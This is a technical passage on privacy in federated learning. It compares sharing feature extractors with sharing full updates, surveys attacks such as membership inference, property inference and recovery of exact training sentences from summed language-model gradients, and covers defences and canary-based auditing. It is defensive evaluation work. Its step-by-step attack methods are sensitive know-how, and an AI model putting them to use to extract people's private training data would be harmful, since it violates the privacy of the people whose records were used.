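Finished language models can reveal such properties too. In *Can We Infer Confidential Properties of Training Data from LLMs?*, Huang, Yadav and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned several models on medical conversations and inferred properties of the whole dataset, such as patient demographics or how common a disease was. One attack analyses text that the model generates, and a recipient without the output layer couldn't generate that text directly.

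In the domain-name study, the sensitive trait would belong to an organisation's network rather than to a person. A recipient might train extractors with and without the failed lookups typical of one outdated program, then compare them with the extractor it received to infer whether the sender's network runs that program. Each of the four organisations already has harmless names from its own network to build such a test. Drichel and colleagues did not consider this attack.

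### An experiment on a large model

The motion-data network is far smaller than current language models, which have fully connected layers in every transformer block. Participants also often send only low-rank updates, as in *DP-FedLoRA* (2025). *Toward Efficient Membership Inference Attacks against Federated Large Language Models* (2026) notes that these small uploads limit gradient-based membership attacks. Some risk remains, since *LoRA-Leak* (2025) still reached an AUC of 0.775 when testing whether individual records were in the training data.

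A useful experiment would fine-tune a recent open-weight language model to classify the sentiment of texts by several hundred authors, each acting as one participant. The trait could be the author's home region, which has little to do with sentiment. The same authors would take part in four versions:

- Participants share every low-rank update and the head.
- They keep only the head private.
- They keep the head and the updates to the upper half of the blocks private.
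- They keep the head and the updates to the lower half private.

The last version separates the effect of which layers are private from the effect of how many are private. If traits leak less only because the attacker receives fewer values, withholding the lower half of the layers should help as much as withholding the upper half.

The attacker should train on other authors and give each simulated participant its own private layers, so that its classifier learns which patterns persist across different heads. It should also combine evidence across rounds and try to recover the texts' tokens from the same updates. If private upper layers hide traits better than they hide inputs, the accuracy of trait inference should fall sharply in the third version while token recovery stays nearly the same. Reliably detecting a fall in accuracy from 80 to 70 percent would require testing about 300 authors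 in each version, more than twelve times the number of people in MotionSense.

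## Choosing protections for each scheme

Repeated sharing needs only the sum of the participants' updates, whether they send the whole network or just the extractor. In one-time sharing, recipients run the extractors side by side, so they need each one separate and intact. This requirement rules out most of the usual protections for one-time sharing, regardless of their overhead.

### Secure aggregation

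Secure aggregation lets a server learn only the sum of the participants' updates. *Eluding Secure Aggregation in Federated Learning via Model Inconsistency* (Pasquini, Francati and Ateniese, 2021) describes two aims: obscuring each participant's contribution by adding many updates together, and preventing the server from linking any sensitive information it still recovers to a particular participant.

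The usual protocol masks each update with random numbers. Every pair of participants agrees on a secret random number, which one of them adds to its update and the other subtracts from its own. Suppose A, B and C hold the values 4, 7 and 1. A and B agree on 50, A and C on 20, and B and C on 90.

- A sends 4 + 50 + 20 = 74.
- B sends 7 − 50 + 90 = 47.
- C sends 1 − 20 − 90 = −109.

The server adds the three messages and gets 12, which is 4 + 7 + 1. Real protocols use a separate mask for every parameter and wrap the arithmetic around a fixed large number, so that each message looks random. They also need a way to remove the masks of a participant that drops out during a round.

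Secure aggregation costs the model no accuracy apart from rounding, and it works equally well for full updates and extractor updates. It blocks attacks that need one participant's update, such as FedMIA and GDBR. It doesn't protect the averaged model, and a server can still infer some traits from changes in who takes part. It is also weaker in small groups, where each participant can subtract its own update and see the average of only a few others.

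Secure aggregation doesn't work for one-time sharing, because the sum of extractors with different starting weights isn't a working extractor. The parties could instead send their extractors through an intermediary that removes the names, but this would only hide who owns which extractor. Even that might fail in the domain-name case. The classifiers trained on Aachen's traffic had learned to recognise the university's own domain, so a recipient could test each extractor with the parties' public domains and guess its owner.

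### Recovering sentences from a sum

Shrikanth, Dambalkar and colleagues (2026), in *Stealing Exact Training Data from Other Clients During Federated Learning*, showed that a sum can still reveal private text. Their attacker is an ordinary participant that follows the protocol while several parties fine-tune a language model. It subtracts the old global model from the new one and removes its own contribution, which leaves the average gradient of the others. Secure aggregation doesn't hide this average. The attack then takes four steps:

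1. The attacker lists the tokens in the private texts, which are the ones with non-zero rows in the gradient of the input table.
2. It builds candidate sentences one token at a time. The output layer's gradient has a row for each token, and the row reflects the model's internal state just before that token appeared in the private texts. The attacker runs a partial sentence through the model and looks for tokens whose rows match the resulting state, with a preference for fluent text.
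3. It computes the gradient that each candidate would produce. It accepts the candidate only if this gradient shows up in the average at a consistent strength for at least three of the sentence's tokens.
4. It subtracts the accepted sentences from the average and repeats the search.

In the main test, the average covered 128 sentences from film reviews, 32 from each of four participants. The attack recovered 100 of them word for word and accepted no false ones. The first pass found 51, and the subtraction step found the other 49. The sentences contained 2,048 tokens in total, more than the 768 numbers the model uses to represent each token, so earlier tests like DAGER's would have failed.

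Recovery fell to 41–43 percent with 512 sentences, whether the extra ones came from more participants or larger batches, and approached zero for the largest sums. The attack recovered every email sentence when sentences were limited to 48 tokens or fewer, but far fewer at 96 tokens, where a third of the sentences it accepted were wrong. The attack works best on models whose layers have a particular parallel structure, though a reduced version recovered some sentences from GPT-2, whose layers are structured differently.

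Clipping the gradients had no effect on the attack, but adding random noise reduced recovery to zero at every noise level tested. Secure aggregation therefore also needs noise when participants train language models on short private texts.

Keeping the output layer private might also help. When Shrikanth and colleagues removed the comparison with that layer's gradient from their attack, it recovered no sentences. Participants with private output layers would withhold this gradient, although the input table would still reveal which tokens they used. Some models, including GPT-2, use the same table for input and output, so participants can't share one and withhold the other. The paper doesn't test private output layers.

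A server can also defeat secure aggregation by sending different models to different participants, as Pasquini and colleagues showed, so participants should check that they all received the same model.

### Differential privacy

Differential privacy limits how much one person's data can change what a training procedure releases. A randomised procedure M satisfies it if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one record and any set of outcomes E:

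Pr[M(D) ∈ E] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ E] + δ

The parameter δ is a small allowance, often 0.00001. The definition limits membership inference because E can be the outcome "the attack flags this record". If an attack flags 0.1 percent of non-members, then at ε = 1 it can flag at most about 0.27 percent of members. At ε = 4 the limit is 5.5 percent. At ε = 8 it is above 100 percent, so the guarantee excludes nothing at that false positive rate. Without noise, FedMIA caught 67 percent of members at the same false positive rate.

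Training with this guarantee changes each step as follows:

1. The participant computes the gradient of each record in the batch separately.
2. It shortens every gradient that is longer than a limit C. With C = 1, the gradient (3, 4), which has length 5, becomes (0.6, 0.8).
3. It adds the gradients together and adds a random number to every entry, drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation σC.
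4. It divides by the batch size and updates the parameters.

Clipping limits how far one record can move the sum, and the noise hides a movement of that size.

A stronger version protects all of a user's data at once. *Personalization Improves Privacy-Accuracy Tradeoffs in Federated Learning* (Bietti, Wei and colleagues, 2022) uses this version, clipping each user's whole update and adding noise to the average. The noise needed is inversely proportional to the number of users, so four organisations would need 250 times as much as 1,000 users. Four organisations that know they are working together also have little reason to hide that they took part. Protecting individual records suits them better.

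The amount of noise needed also depends on who adds it. If participants don't trust the server, each must add enough noise to protect its own update. With secure aggregation, each can add less. Four participants can each add noise with half the required standard deviation, because the sum of four independent contributions has twice the standard deviation of one.

Accuracy drops substantially when each participant adds noise independently. *Local Differential Privacy is Not Enough* (You, Dong and colleagues, 2025) cites a system in which this noise reduced accuracy by up to 52 percent at ε = 1 and 24 percent at ε = 10. In the motion-data study, noise on full updates reduced accuracy by 6 to 10 percent. *Local Differential Privacy is Not Enough* also shows that a server that alters the model can still reconstruct private images at ε = 10, where the guarantee is very weak because e^ε is about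 22,000.

#### A single release gets no discount

One-time sharing reveals one finished extractor instead of a long series of updates, but standard accounting doesn't give it a smaller ε. The usual proof assumes an adversary sees every noisy training step and adds up the privacy loss over all of them. Anyone who saw every step could work out the finished extractor, so it can't reveal more than the steps do, and the same ε applies to it.

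A party that takes 24,000 noisy training steps gets the same privacy guarantee whether it sends 100 updates of 240 steps each or one extractor at the end. The single extractor may well leak less, but the standard calculation can't show how much less.

The owner also can't use less noise by adding it only once, after training. Nobody knows how far one record can move the weights of a deep network over thousands of steps, so the owner would have to clip the total change from training. Noise large enough to hide that whole change would ruin the extractor.

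More data does reduce the cost. Wang, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Privacy-Preserving Federated Prompt Tuning under Data Heterogeneity*, give the required noise for a participant with n records, batches of size B and S steps in total, where c is a constant:

σ ≥ c · (B / n) · √(S · ln(1/δ)) / ε

The participant divides the noise by B when it averages the batch, so B cancels and the noise in each step is inversely proportional to n. With the same ε and number of steps, an organisation in the domain-name study with 446,000 names would need about 740 times less noise than a phone with 600 records. Differential privacy is therefore realistic for these organisations, and it is the only protection in this section that also works for one-time sharing.

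#### Noise depends on the size of the shared part

Each shared parameter gets its own random number, so the length of the noise vector grows with the square root of the number of parameters. For the small digit classifier, the length is about 319 times the standard deviation of each random number for the full model and 317 times for the extractor alone. Withholding the head therefore shortens the noise vector by less than 1 percent.

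With a batch of 50, σ = 1 and C = 1, the noise in a full update has a length of about 6.4, while the average of the clipped gradients has a length of at most 1. Training can still work because the noise points in a new random direction at each step, while the gradient's direction tends to be steadier.

Using small modules on a frozen public model reduces the noise much more. The noise added to a full 768 by 768 matrix has a length of 768 standard deviations, compared with about 111 for a rank-8 correction to that matrix.

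Wang and colleagues used this effect to adapt CLIP, a public model that links images and text. Participants exchanged 2,048 numbers per round instead of 16,384, which reduces the magnitude of the noise by a factor of 2.8, and each kept a further part of the prompt private. Each method's score combined its accuracy on a participant's own test data with its accuracy on other participants' data. On pet photographs at ε = 1, their method scored 90.2 percent, compared with 68.3 percent for an earlier private method. Their score fell to 75.7 percent with full-size shared prompts and to 73.5 percent without the part of the prompt kept private. On CIFAR-10, either change lowered the score by only about one point.

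They also tested membership inference with an attacker that saw the updates and could query the finished personal models. Its AUC was 0.947 without noise and between 0.55 and 0.58 with noise for every ε from 0.25 to 1.

### Heads that need no noise

A private head still helps a great deal. Because participants never release their heads, they can train them without noise and use them to make up for some of the errors in the noisy shared part.

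Bietti and colleagues gave each user private parameters that are added to a shared set, and put noise only on updates to the shared set. In their error bound, the error due to privacy grows with the number of shared parameters and falls with the number of users, but more data per user doesn't reduce it. Users with plenty of data should therefore rely more on local training. For predicting tags on programming questions, the best approach shifted from a mixture of local and shared learning to mostly local learning when noise was added. On handwritten digits with a shared convolutional extractor, purely local learning did very poorly because the extractor kept its random starting weights. A useful extractor has to be learned from someone's data, which uses some of the privacy budget.

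*Share Your Representation Only* (Shen, Hassani and colleagues, 2023) describes a scheme based on FedRep in which a trusted server, or a cryptographic protocol in its place, clips the participants' extractor updates, averages them and adds noise.

They argue that private heads reduce the harm from clipping as well as from noise. If two participants have opposite tastes, the best shared head fits neither, and both keep producing large gradients however long they train. Clipping then discards part of every gradient and permanently distorts the result. With private heads, both participants can fit their data, so their extractor gradients shrink and clipping discards little. For linear models, they proved that the error is smaller than in the best earlier result by a factor that grows with the square root of the number of inputs. In a CIFAR-10 test with 500 participants, their method was more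 accurate than training alone even at ε = 0.5.

*Private Model Personalization Revisited* also studies linear models under user-level privacy, and its error bound separates the two costs:

extra error ≤ Γ² · (distance between the learned and the ideal extractor)² + R²k / m

Here Γ limits the size of a user's ideal head, R measures label noise, k is the number of features and m is the number of records the user has for fitting the head. Privacy noise affects only the first term, so with 10 features the second term is 0.1R² for a user with 100 records and 0.01R² for one with 1,000, whatever the value of ε.

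Guo, Zeng and colleagues compared these methods with full updates with added noise in *A New Federated Learning Framework Against Gradient Inversion Attacks*. Their 2025 experiments used 20 participants with uneven mixes of classes.

| Method | Handwritten characters (EMNIST) | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Each participant alone | 73.4% | 65.5% |
| Full updates without noise | 72.8% | 70.0% |
| Full updates with noise | 35.1% | 29.1% |
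| Shen and colleagues' method | 68.8% | 50.9% |
| Bietti and colleagues' method | 71.2% | 52.2% |

Keeping part of the model private recovered most of the accuracy lost to noise on EMNIST and about half of it on CIFAR-10. Both private methods were still less accurate than training alone, which seems to contradict the result with 500 participants. The difference is probably due to the smaller group and to where the noise was added. Guo, Huang and colleagues (2026) report the same figures for the noisy methods, with ε = 4, in *A Novel Federated Learning Framework for Defending Against Gradient Inversion Attacks*, and explain that they added the noise before aggregation. Both methods were designed for noise on the aggregate, which reduces accuracy much less.

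#### When the guarantee doesn't hold

The guarantee in these methods covers what a participant shares. It protects the participant even if all the other participants collude, but not if the participant releases its own head, which it trained without noise.

Protecting single records instead of whole users raises a further problem. Changing one record changes the private head, which changes the extractor gradients of every other record. In a batch of 32, the sum of the clipped gradients could change by up to 64 times the clipping limit, but the noise is only large enough to hide the change caused directly by one record. Wang and colleagues' proof covers only this direct effect, so their guarantee for single records appears to be incomplete. The user-level methods avoid the problem because they clip a participant's whole update.

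Organisations that want to protect single records can train the head with noise too, even though they never release it. Alternatively, they can train the extractor under a fixed common head, as in FedBABU, and fit their own heads without noise at the end. Both options also work for one-time sharing. The owner trains with noise and hands over the extractor, and each recipient fits a new head to its own data without noise, because it doesn't share that head.

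### Encrypting part of the update

Homomorphic encryption lets a server add up encrypted numbers without decrypting them. Participants hold the key and decrypt the sum, so the server doesn't learn even that. Accuracy stays almost the same, but Guo and colleagues describe the computation and traffic as too heavy for networks with many parameters. Partial encryption reduces both by encrypting only some of the entries.

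Which gradient entries participants hide matters more than how many. GDBR showed that labels can still be recovered when only the head's gradient is encrypted, and hiding whole blocks of GPT-2 left most of the words recoverable. Hiding the largest entries worked better in tests by Gu and colleagues, but participants had to hide 10 to 40 percent of the entries, depending on the network.

Those figures apply to particular attacks. If the network begins with a fully connected layer and the update covers a single record, any non-zero row of that layer's gradient reveals the input. Encrypting only the largest entries might leave some of these rows unencrypted, so participants would have to encrypt the whole layer. That layer holds 98.7 percent of the parameters in the small digit classifier, so partial encryption would save almost nothing there.

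Participants need to encrypt the same positions so that the server can add up the unencrypted values. If they choose positions from their private gradients, the choice itself can leak information. In a text model, for example, the largest gradient entries in the input embedding table are in the rows for tokens that a participant used. Participants should choose the positions using public data instead.

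Partial encryption can protect repeatedly shared feature extractors or full model updates from the server, but not from the other participants, who decrypt the average. Any participant who colludes with the server can give it the key. Groups that can run secure aggregation will usually find it simpler to mask the whole update. Partial encryption doesn't help when an extractor is shared only once, because recipients need all its weights to run it.

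### Sharing a network that generates the extractor

Guo and colleagues proposed HyperFL in 2025. Each participant has a private list of 64 numbers, called an embedding, and a network that turns it into the weights of an extractor. Participants share only their updates to this network and keep the embedding, extractor and head local.

HyperFL reached 76.3 percent accuracy on EMNIST and 73.0 percent on CIFAR-10 in the table's experiments, more than either full updates without noise or training alone. Each HyperFL round took 37 seconds, compared with 23 seconds for ordinary federated averaging and 194 to 223 seconds for the methods with noise. However, the generating network was about 60 times as large as the model it produced, so on EMNIST participants had to send 6.9 million numbers instead of about 116,000.

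The 2026 version, HyperFL++, compresses the generating network. It builds a long row of weights by multiplying each number in one short row by each number in another, so two rows of 100 numbers can stand in for a row of 10,000. This cut the numbers sent per round on CIFAR-10 to 84,556, compared with 106,400 for federated averaging. HyperFL++ also needed 42 rounds to reach 95 percent of federated averaging's final accuracy, while federated averaging needed 123, so it sent about a quarter as much in total. Its accuracy was 71.8 percent on CIFAR-10 and 78.2 percent on EMNIST. Each round took roughly twice as much computation.

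The team tested privacy with Geiping and colleagues' attack on 50 images, one at a time. On CIFAR-10, reconstructions reached 16.2 dB from ordinary updates and about 8.3 dB from either version of HyperFL, within the 7.9 to 9.8 dB range of the methods that add noise. An earlier system that kept the generating network and the embeddings on the server leaked almost as much as ordinary updates, at 16.0 dB, so the protection depends on keeping the embedding private.

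Hiding the embedding from the server may be difficult. Guo and colleagues argue that the server can't recover it because a search would require the private head. But the first layer of the generating network is fully connected and takes only the embedding as input. If that layer has biases, the server can divide its weight gradients by its bias gradients to get the embedding without knowing the head. Averaging over a batch doesn't prevent this, because every record in the batch uses the same embedding. Over several local steps the embedding changes a little, so the division gives an approximate value.

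A server that had the embedding could generate the extractor. In the uncompressed version, the last layer's bias gradients would also equal the extractor's gradient, so HyperFL would then protect a participant about as well as ordinary repeated extractor sharing. The compressed version sends only mixtures of that gradient, so it should hide more. Neither version has a formal privacy guarantee, but participants can add secure aggregation or noise to either. Generating the extractor adds no protection to one-time sharing, because the recipient would also need the embedding and would then have the extractor.

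## Measuring the difference on your own system

Published attack results come from other networks and data, so anyone choosing between schemes needs to test them on their own system. A fair test changes only the sharing scheme and uses the best attack each scheme allows.

### A procedure for comparing schemes

1. Fix the data. Train every scheme on the same records, divided among the parties in the same way, and keep back records from the same source as non-members.
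2. Fix the adversary. Decide who it is, whether it follows the protocol, and which records and labels it already has.
3. Fix the accuracy. Choose a target that every scheme can reach and tune each scheme to it.
4. Save everything that each scheme sends during a real training run, with the sender, the recipient and the round.
5. Run every attack that those messages allow, and adapt it to each scheme.
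6. Report the results for the worst-affected records as well as the average.

Adapting the attack to extractor updates can change how much protection a private head appears to give. In a hypothetical example, an attack identifies 30 percent of training-set members from full updates. Run unchanged on extractor updates, it identifies 3 percent, because it relies on the head's gradient, which those updates omit. Retrained on extractor updates with a substitute head, it identifies 24 percent. Keeping the head private therefore lowers the share identified by 6 percentage points, not the 27 measured with the unchanged attack.

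Testers can skip an attack only if it needs something that the scheme never shares and the attacker can't replace. *Investigating Privacy Attacks in the Gray-Box Setting to Enhance Collaborative Learning Schemes* (2024) applies this reasoning to models with a private first layer. Some inversion attacks need the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, which depends on that layer, so testers can rule them out without an experiment. Extractor sharing shares the first layer, and an attacker can train a substitute for the missing head, so these attacks still need testing.

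To separate the effect of sharing the head (the last layer) from the effect of sharing over many rounds, testers should include an extractor shared repeatedly and a finished classifier shared whole. They can attack that classifier with and without its head, and any difference must come from the head because the other weights are identical.

The comparison should also include full updates with a little noise. *Evaluations of Machine Learning Privacy Defenses are Misleading* (Aerni, Zhang and Tramèr, 2024) compared five defences without formal guarantees to training with noise, all tuned to at least 88 percent accuracy on CIFAR-10. The noise was too weak to give a meaningful formal guarantee (ε was above 3,000), but an attack still found ten times as many members in the best of the five defences as in the noisy model. Keeping the head private also has no formal guarantee, so it should beat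 weak noise at the same accuracy before anyone relies on it.

### The worst-affected records

Averages can hide a complete loss of privacy for a few people. Aerni and colleagues imagine a system that reveals whether one particular person's record was in the training data and nothing else. That person has no privacy, but an attack tested on the whole dataset would barely beat guessing, and adding more records to the test would make the system look even safer.

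One study found a similar pattern in real classifiers. It used 20,000 models, each trained on a random half of CIFAR-10's training images, to measure how well an attack detected whether each image had been used in training. At a false positive rate of 0.1 percent, the attack detected the most exposed image 99.9 percent of the time, but only 4 percent of training images overall. The most exposed images were mislabelled, ambiguous or unusual, such as a boat on land.

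Canaries make this measurement practical. Aerni and colleagues planted 500 canaries, each in a random half of 64 training sets. They trained a model on each set and attacked it using the other 63 models for reference. This gives 32,000 guesses, about half of them for absent canaries, so a false positive rate of 0.1 percent corresponds to about 16 wrong flags. At that false positive rate, mislabelled images used as canaries had a true positive rate close to that of the most exposed image. The rate for the 500 most exposed real images was only 63 percent.

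The best canaries depend on how the network is trained. One of the five defences trained an encoder without labels and then fitted a linear head. A standard attack on the complete classifier found 5.8 percent of members. Comparing the encoder's outputs for altered copies of each image found about three times as many. Mislabelled images were poor canaries because the encoder's training used no labels, but using images from a different dataset raised the detection rate to as much as 65 percent.

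For ordinary classifiers, the advantage of seeing the model's internals is less clear. *A Critical Review on the Effectiveness and Privacy Threats* (2026) argues that attacks using only the model's outputs do nearly as well as those using its internals, because the loss contains most of the membership signal. Testers should therefore run a strong loss-based attack on the complete classifier as the baseline for any attack on its extractor.

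### Turning canaries into a privacy estimate

Testers can convert canary results into a lower bound on ε and compare it with a formal guarantee. *Canaries in the Bank* (2026) derives the bound from the definition of differential privacy:

ε ≥ ln((TPR − δ) / FPR)

Here TPR and FPR are the attack's true and false positive rates on the canaries. A cautious tester uses the lower confidence limit for TPR and the upper limit for FPR, and sets the attack's threshold before looking at these canaries.

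Suppose a tester plants 250 canaries and holds back another 250, and the attack flags 100 of the planted ones and none of the others. The 95 percent confidence limits are about 35 percent for TPR and 1.2 percent for FPR, so ε is at least 3.4. Even if the attack had flagged every planted canary, the bound would be only 4.4, so a small test can't prove a large leak. The formula also assumes independent trials, but canaries in the same training run can affect one another, so audits based on one run need a modified calculation.

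Different tools use similar names for different quantities. *PrivacyGuard* (2025), an auditing framework, defines "empirical epsilon" as the highest upper confidence limit across many thresholds. That figure tends to exceed a cautious lower bound from the same canaries, so testers should compute ε the same way for every scheme.

#### Auditing a single federated run

*One-shot Empirical Privacy Estimation for Federated Learning* (Andrew, Kairouz et al., 2023) avoids repeated training by adding canary clients to the normal run. Each canary client sends a random update instead of one computed from data. After training, the auditor measures the cosine similarity between each canary's update and the final model. For canaries that never took part, this similarity averages zero, with a standard deviation of 1/√d in a model with d parameters. The test model had 4.1 million parameters, so the standard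 deviation was about 0.0005, and about one in 740 such canaries would have a similarity above 0.0015 by chance. The further the participating canaries' similarities lie from this distribution, the higher the estimated ε.

If the adversary sees every round's average update, the auditor takes each canary's highest similarity to any of those updates and compares it with the same score for canaries that were never sent. The table gives the results for a word-prediction model trained by 341,000 clients, each of which took part once. Adding 1,000 canaries changed the model's accuracy by at most 0.1 percentage points.

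| Noise, relative to the clipping limit | Theoretical ε | Estimate from all updates | Estimate from the final model |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Unlimited | 45,800 | 4.60 |
| 0.0496 | 300 | 382 | 1.97 |
| 0.0986 | 100 | 89.4 | 1.18 |
| 0.2317 | 30 | 2.69 | 0.57 |

An adversary who saw only the final model learned far less, which supports the intuition behind one-time sharing. But that model averaged updates from hundreds of thousands of clients, whereas a one-time extractor comes from one party. The estimate also rose sharply when canaries took part two, four or eight times, and organisations in a small group normally take part in every round. Andrew and colleagues stress that their figure is not a formal bound, so a low estimate shows only that this particular attack would fail. Their estimate of 382 is above the theoretical limit of 300.

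An audit with random updates can't show whether keeping the head private helps, because leaving out a small head barely changes a random update and the results would be almost the same for both schemes. The head matters because it affects how real records become updates, and only canary records can test that. In *CANIFE*, Maddock, Sablayrolles and Stock (2022) craft such records for federated learning and measure the leak in a single round. Their estimates of ε were four to five times lower than the theoretical bound.

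A low estimate can also come from a weak audit. In *Let's Ask Gauss* (2026), Agrawal, Wei and colleagues audited a CIFAR-10 model with a theoretical ε of 8 and obtained a lower bound of about 6.7, while two earlier one-run audits gave 4.7 and 3.3. Their auditor sees every noisy training step, but the recipient of a finished extractor does not. The choice of canaries also matters. In *Optimizing Canaries for Privacy Auditing with Metagradient Descent* (2025), canaries tuned by an optimiser revealed more leakage than random or mislabelled images at larger values of ε, but the advantage was inconsistent at ε = 1.

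### A cheaper check for gradient inversion

*Practical Feasibility of Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning* introduces a probe that helps show whether an attack failed for lack of information in the gradient or because the search went wrong. The data owner has to run it, because it needs the private image:

1. Draw a straight line from random noise to the private image, so that each point is (1 − α) · noise + α · image.
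2. At points along the line, measure how much a small step towards the image improves the match between the gradients.
3. Measure the improvement from ten random steps of the same length.
4. Record whether any random step did better than the step towards the image.

The non-specificity rate is the share of cases in which a random step improves the match more than the step towards the image does, averaged over the first nine tenths of the line. For example, a point counts towards the rate if the step towards the image improves the match by 0.02 and the best random step improves it by 0.03. A rate near 0 means that the gradient singles out the direction of the image. If the rate is near 1, the gradient gives a search that starts from noise no useful direction. The probe needs about 4,000 gradient computations, while one attack run needs about 10,000 that each take more compute.

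The three object detectors, which all resisted full attacks under normal training, had rates between 0.88 and 0.97. With fixed normalisation, the rate fell to 0.00 for YOLOv8-nano, the only detector that then leaked, and to 0.68 for RetinaNet. No network with a high rate leaked its image, but some with low rates resisted too. On small images, ConvNeXt-T had a rate of 0.01 and ViT-B/16 a rate of 0.09, and neither gave a good reconstruction from noise.

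A high rate is therefore a reason to expect gradient matching to fail, but if the rate is low, the tester should run the full attack. At 224 by 224 pixels, the probe gave 0 for every network, including the resistant ones, because its random steps were too weak. The probe also can't rule out exact recovery from a fully connected layer, because that recovery involves no search.

The published experiments compared complete gradients. For extractor updates, the owner could compare only the extractor's gradient entries and run the probe with the real head, then with a substitute. Any increase in the rate with the substitute would indicate how much the unknown head hinders the search.

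### Errors that distort the comparison

Several mistakes make a scheme look safer than it is:

- Testers run an attack built for full models on a partial one. The error shows when the attack improves sharply after training on the same kind of partial update.
- They compare schemes at unequal accuracy. Chang and colleagues found 8.4 percent of members under federated averaging at a 0.5 percent false positive rate, but only 1.9 percent when participants sent single gradients. The models' test accuracies were 72 and 53.6 percent, so the second model may simply have learned less. Plotting leakage against accuracy for both schemes would expose this.
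- They stop the test when accuracy levels off. In the same study, the attack kept improving after accuracy had stopped rising, so the test should include the last round that participants actually run.
- They use too few non-members to set the threshold. Chang and colleagues' attack found 0.5 percent of members, no better than guessing, with 100 non-members and 5.5 percent with 500.
- They compute with too little numerical precision. For YOLOv8-nano, the attack's objective varied by only about 10⁻¹⁰ along the probe's line. The attack produced a uniform image in single precision and visible structure in double precision.

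Other mistakes usually make a scheme look more dangerous:

- Testers give the attacker the labels, which a private head would make harder to recover. This should matter little for domain names, which have only two classes.
- They use batches of one. The test should use the real batch size and number of local steps.
- They attack untrained models. This exaggerates gradient inversion but hides membership leakage. Running both attacks in the first and last rounds shows the difference.

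### Applying the procedure to four organisations

In this example, each of four organisations like those in the domain-name study wants to protect about 223,000 harmless names in its own training set. The adversary is another member that follows the protocol, has a list of candidate names and can train classifiers on its own traffic. There is no server, as in the study by Drichel and colleagues.

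Each organisation invents 500 harmless names and plants half of them in its training data. Some should look machine-generated, making them the equivalent of mislabelled images. Others should resemble the internal names that outdated software looks up, because those are the names the organisation most wants to hide. The invented names shouldn't share an ending, or the network could learn it and leave weaker traces of each name. Only about one in 900 harmless training names would be a canary, so accuracy should barely change.

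The group has to set its limits before testing. These are illustrative:

- An attack may find at most 10 percent of canaries at a 0.1 percent false positive rate. Above that, if 1 percent of the candidates were really in the data, more than half of the flagged names would be correct.
- An attack that tries to tell whether an organisation runs a particular outdated program may classify at most 14 of 20 test models correctly. Guessing would get 15 or more right about 2 percent of the time.

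| | One-time extractors | Repeated extractors | Full updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recipient | The three other organisations, and anyone who obtains their classifiers | The three other organisations, in every round | The three other organisations, in every round |
| Observables | One finished extractor per organisation, and its total change if the starting weights are known | Each organisation's extractor updates | Each organisation's updates to all layers, including the last |
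| Tests | Canary attacks using features and a substitute head; program test on the weights | Canary attacks comparing updates with gradients through a substitute head, combined over rounds; program test on the updates | Canary attacks using exact losses, gradients and confidence trends; program test on the updates |
| Result that rules it out | Either limit exceeded, even with the most noise that accuracy allows | Either limit exceeded on the sum of the other three organisations' updates, with the most noise that accuracy allows | Either limit exceeded on the sum of the other three organisations' updates, with the most noise that accuracy allows |

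The group should first test the two repeated schemes on separate updates. If the schemes fail, the group should add secure aggregation and repeat the attacks on the sum that each member can still compute. Gradient inversion is a lower priority while each update covers a full pass through an organisation's data, but it would become important if the organisations started sending updates computed from a few names.

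Equal accuracy matters here because one-time extractors did better on an organisation's own traffic, while federated learning did better on traffic from outside the group. For own traffic, an example target is a false positive rate of 0.006, just above the best federated variant's result. The organisations could add noise when training the one-time extractors until the false positive rate rises to that level, then compare how much each method leaks. For outside traffic, they could add noise to the federated updates instead, because federated learning has accuracy to spare there.

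One-time sharing is easy to test because each organisation can train 64 extractors with different halves of its canaries and attack them without involving the others. The federated schemes need joint runs or a simulation. For a simulation, RWTH Aachen has enough harmless names to fill four full-sized training sets, but those sets would be more alike than data from four real networks. CESNET would have to make each set smaller, which would probably exaggerate the leak.

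If repeated extractors and full updates leak about equally under adapted attacks, the group can choose between them on accuracy and network traffic. A clear privacy advantage for repeated extractors matters only if it remains after the organisations add secure aggregation to both schemes.
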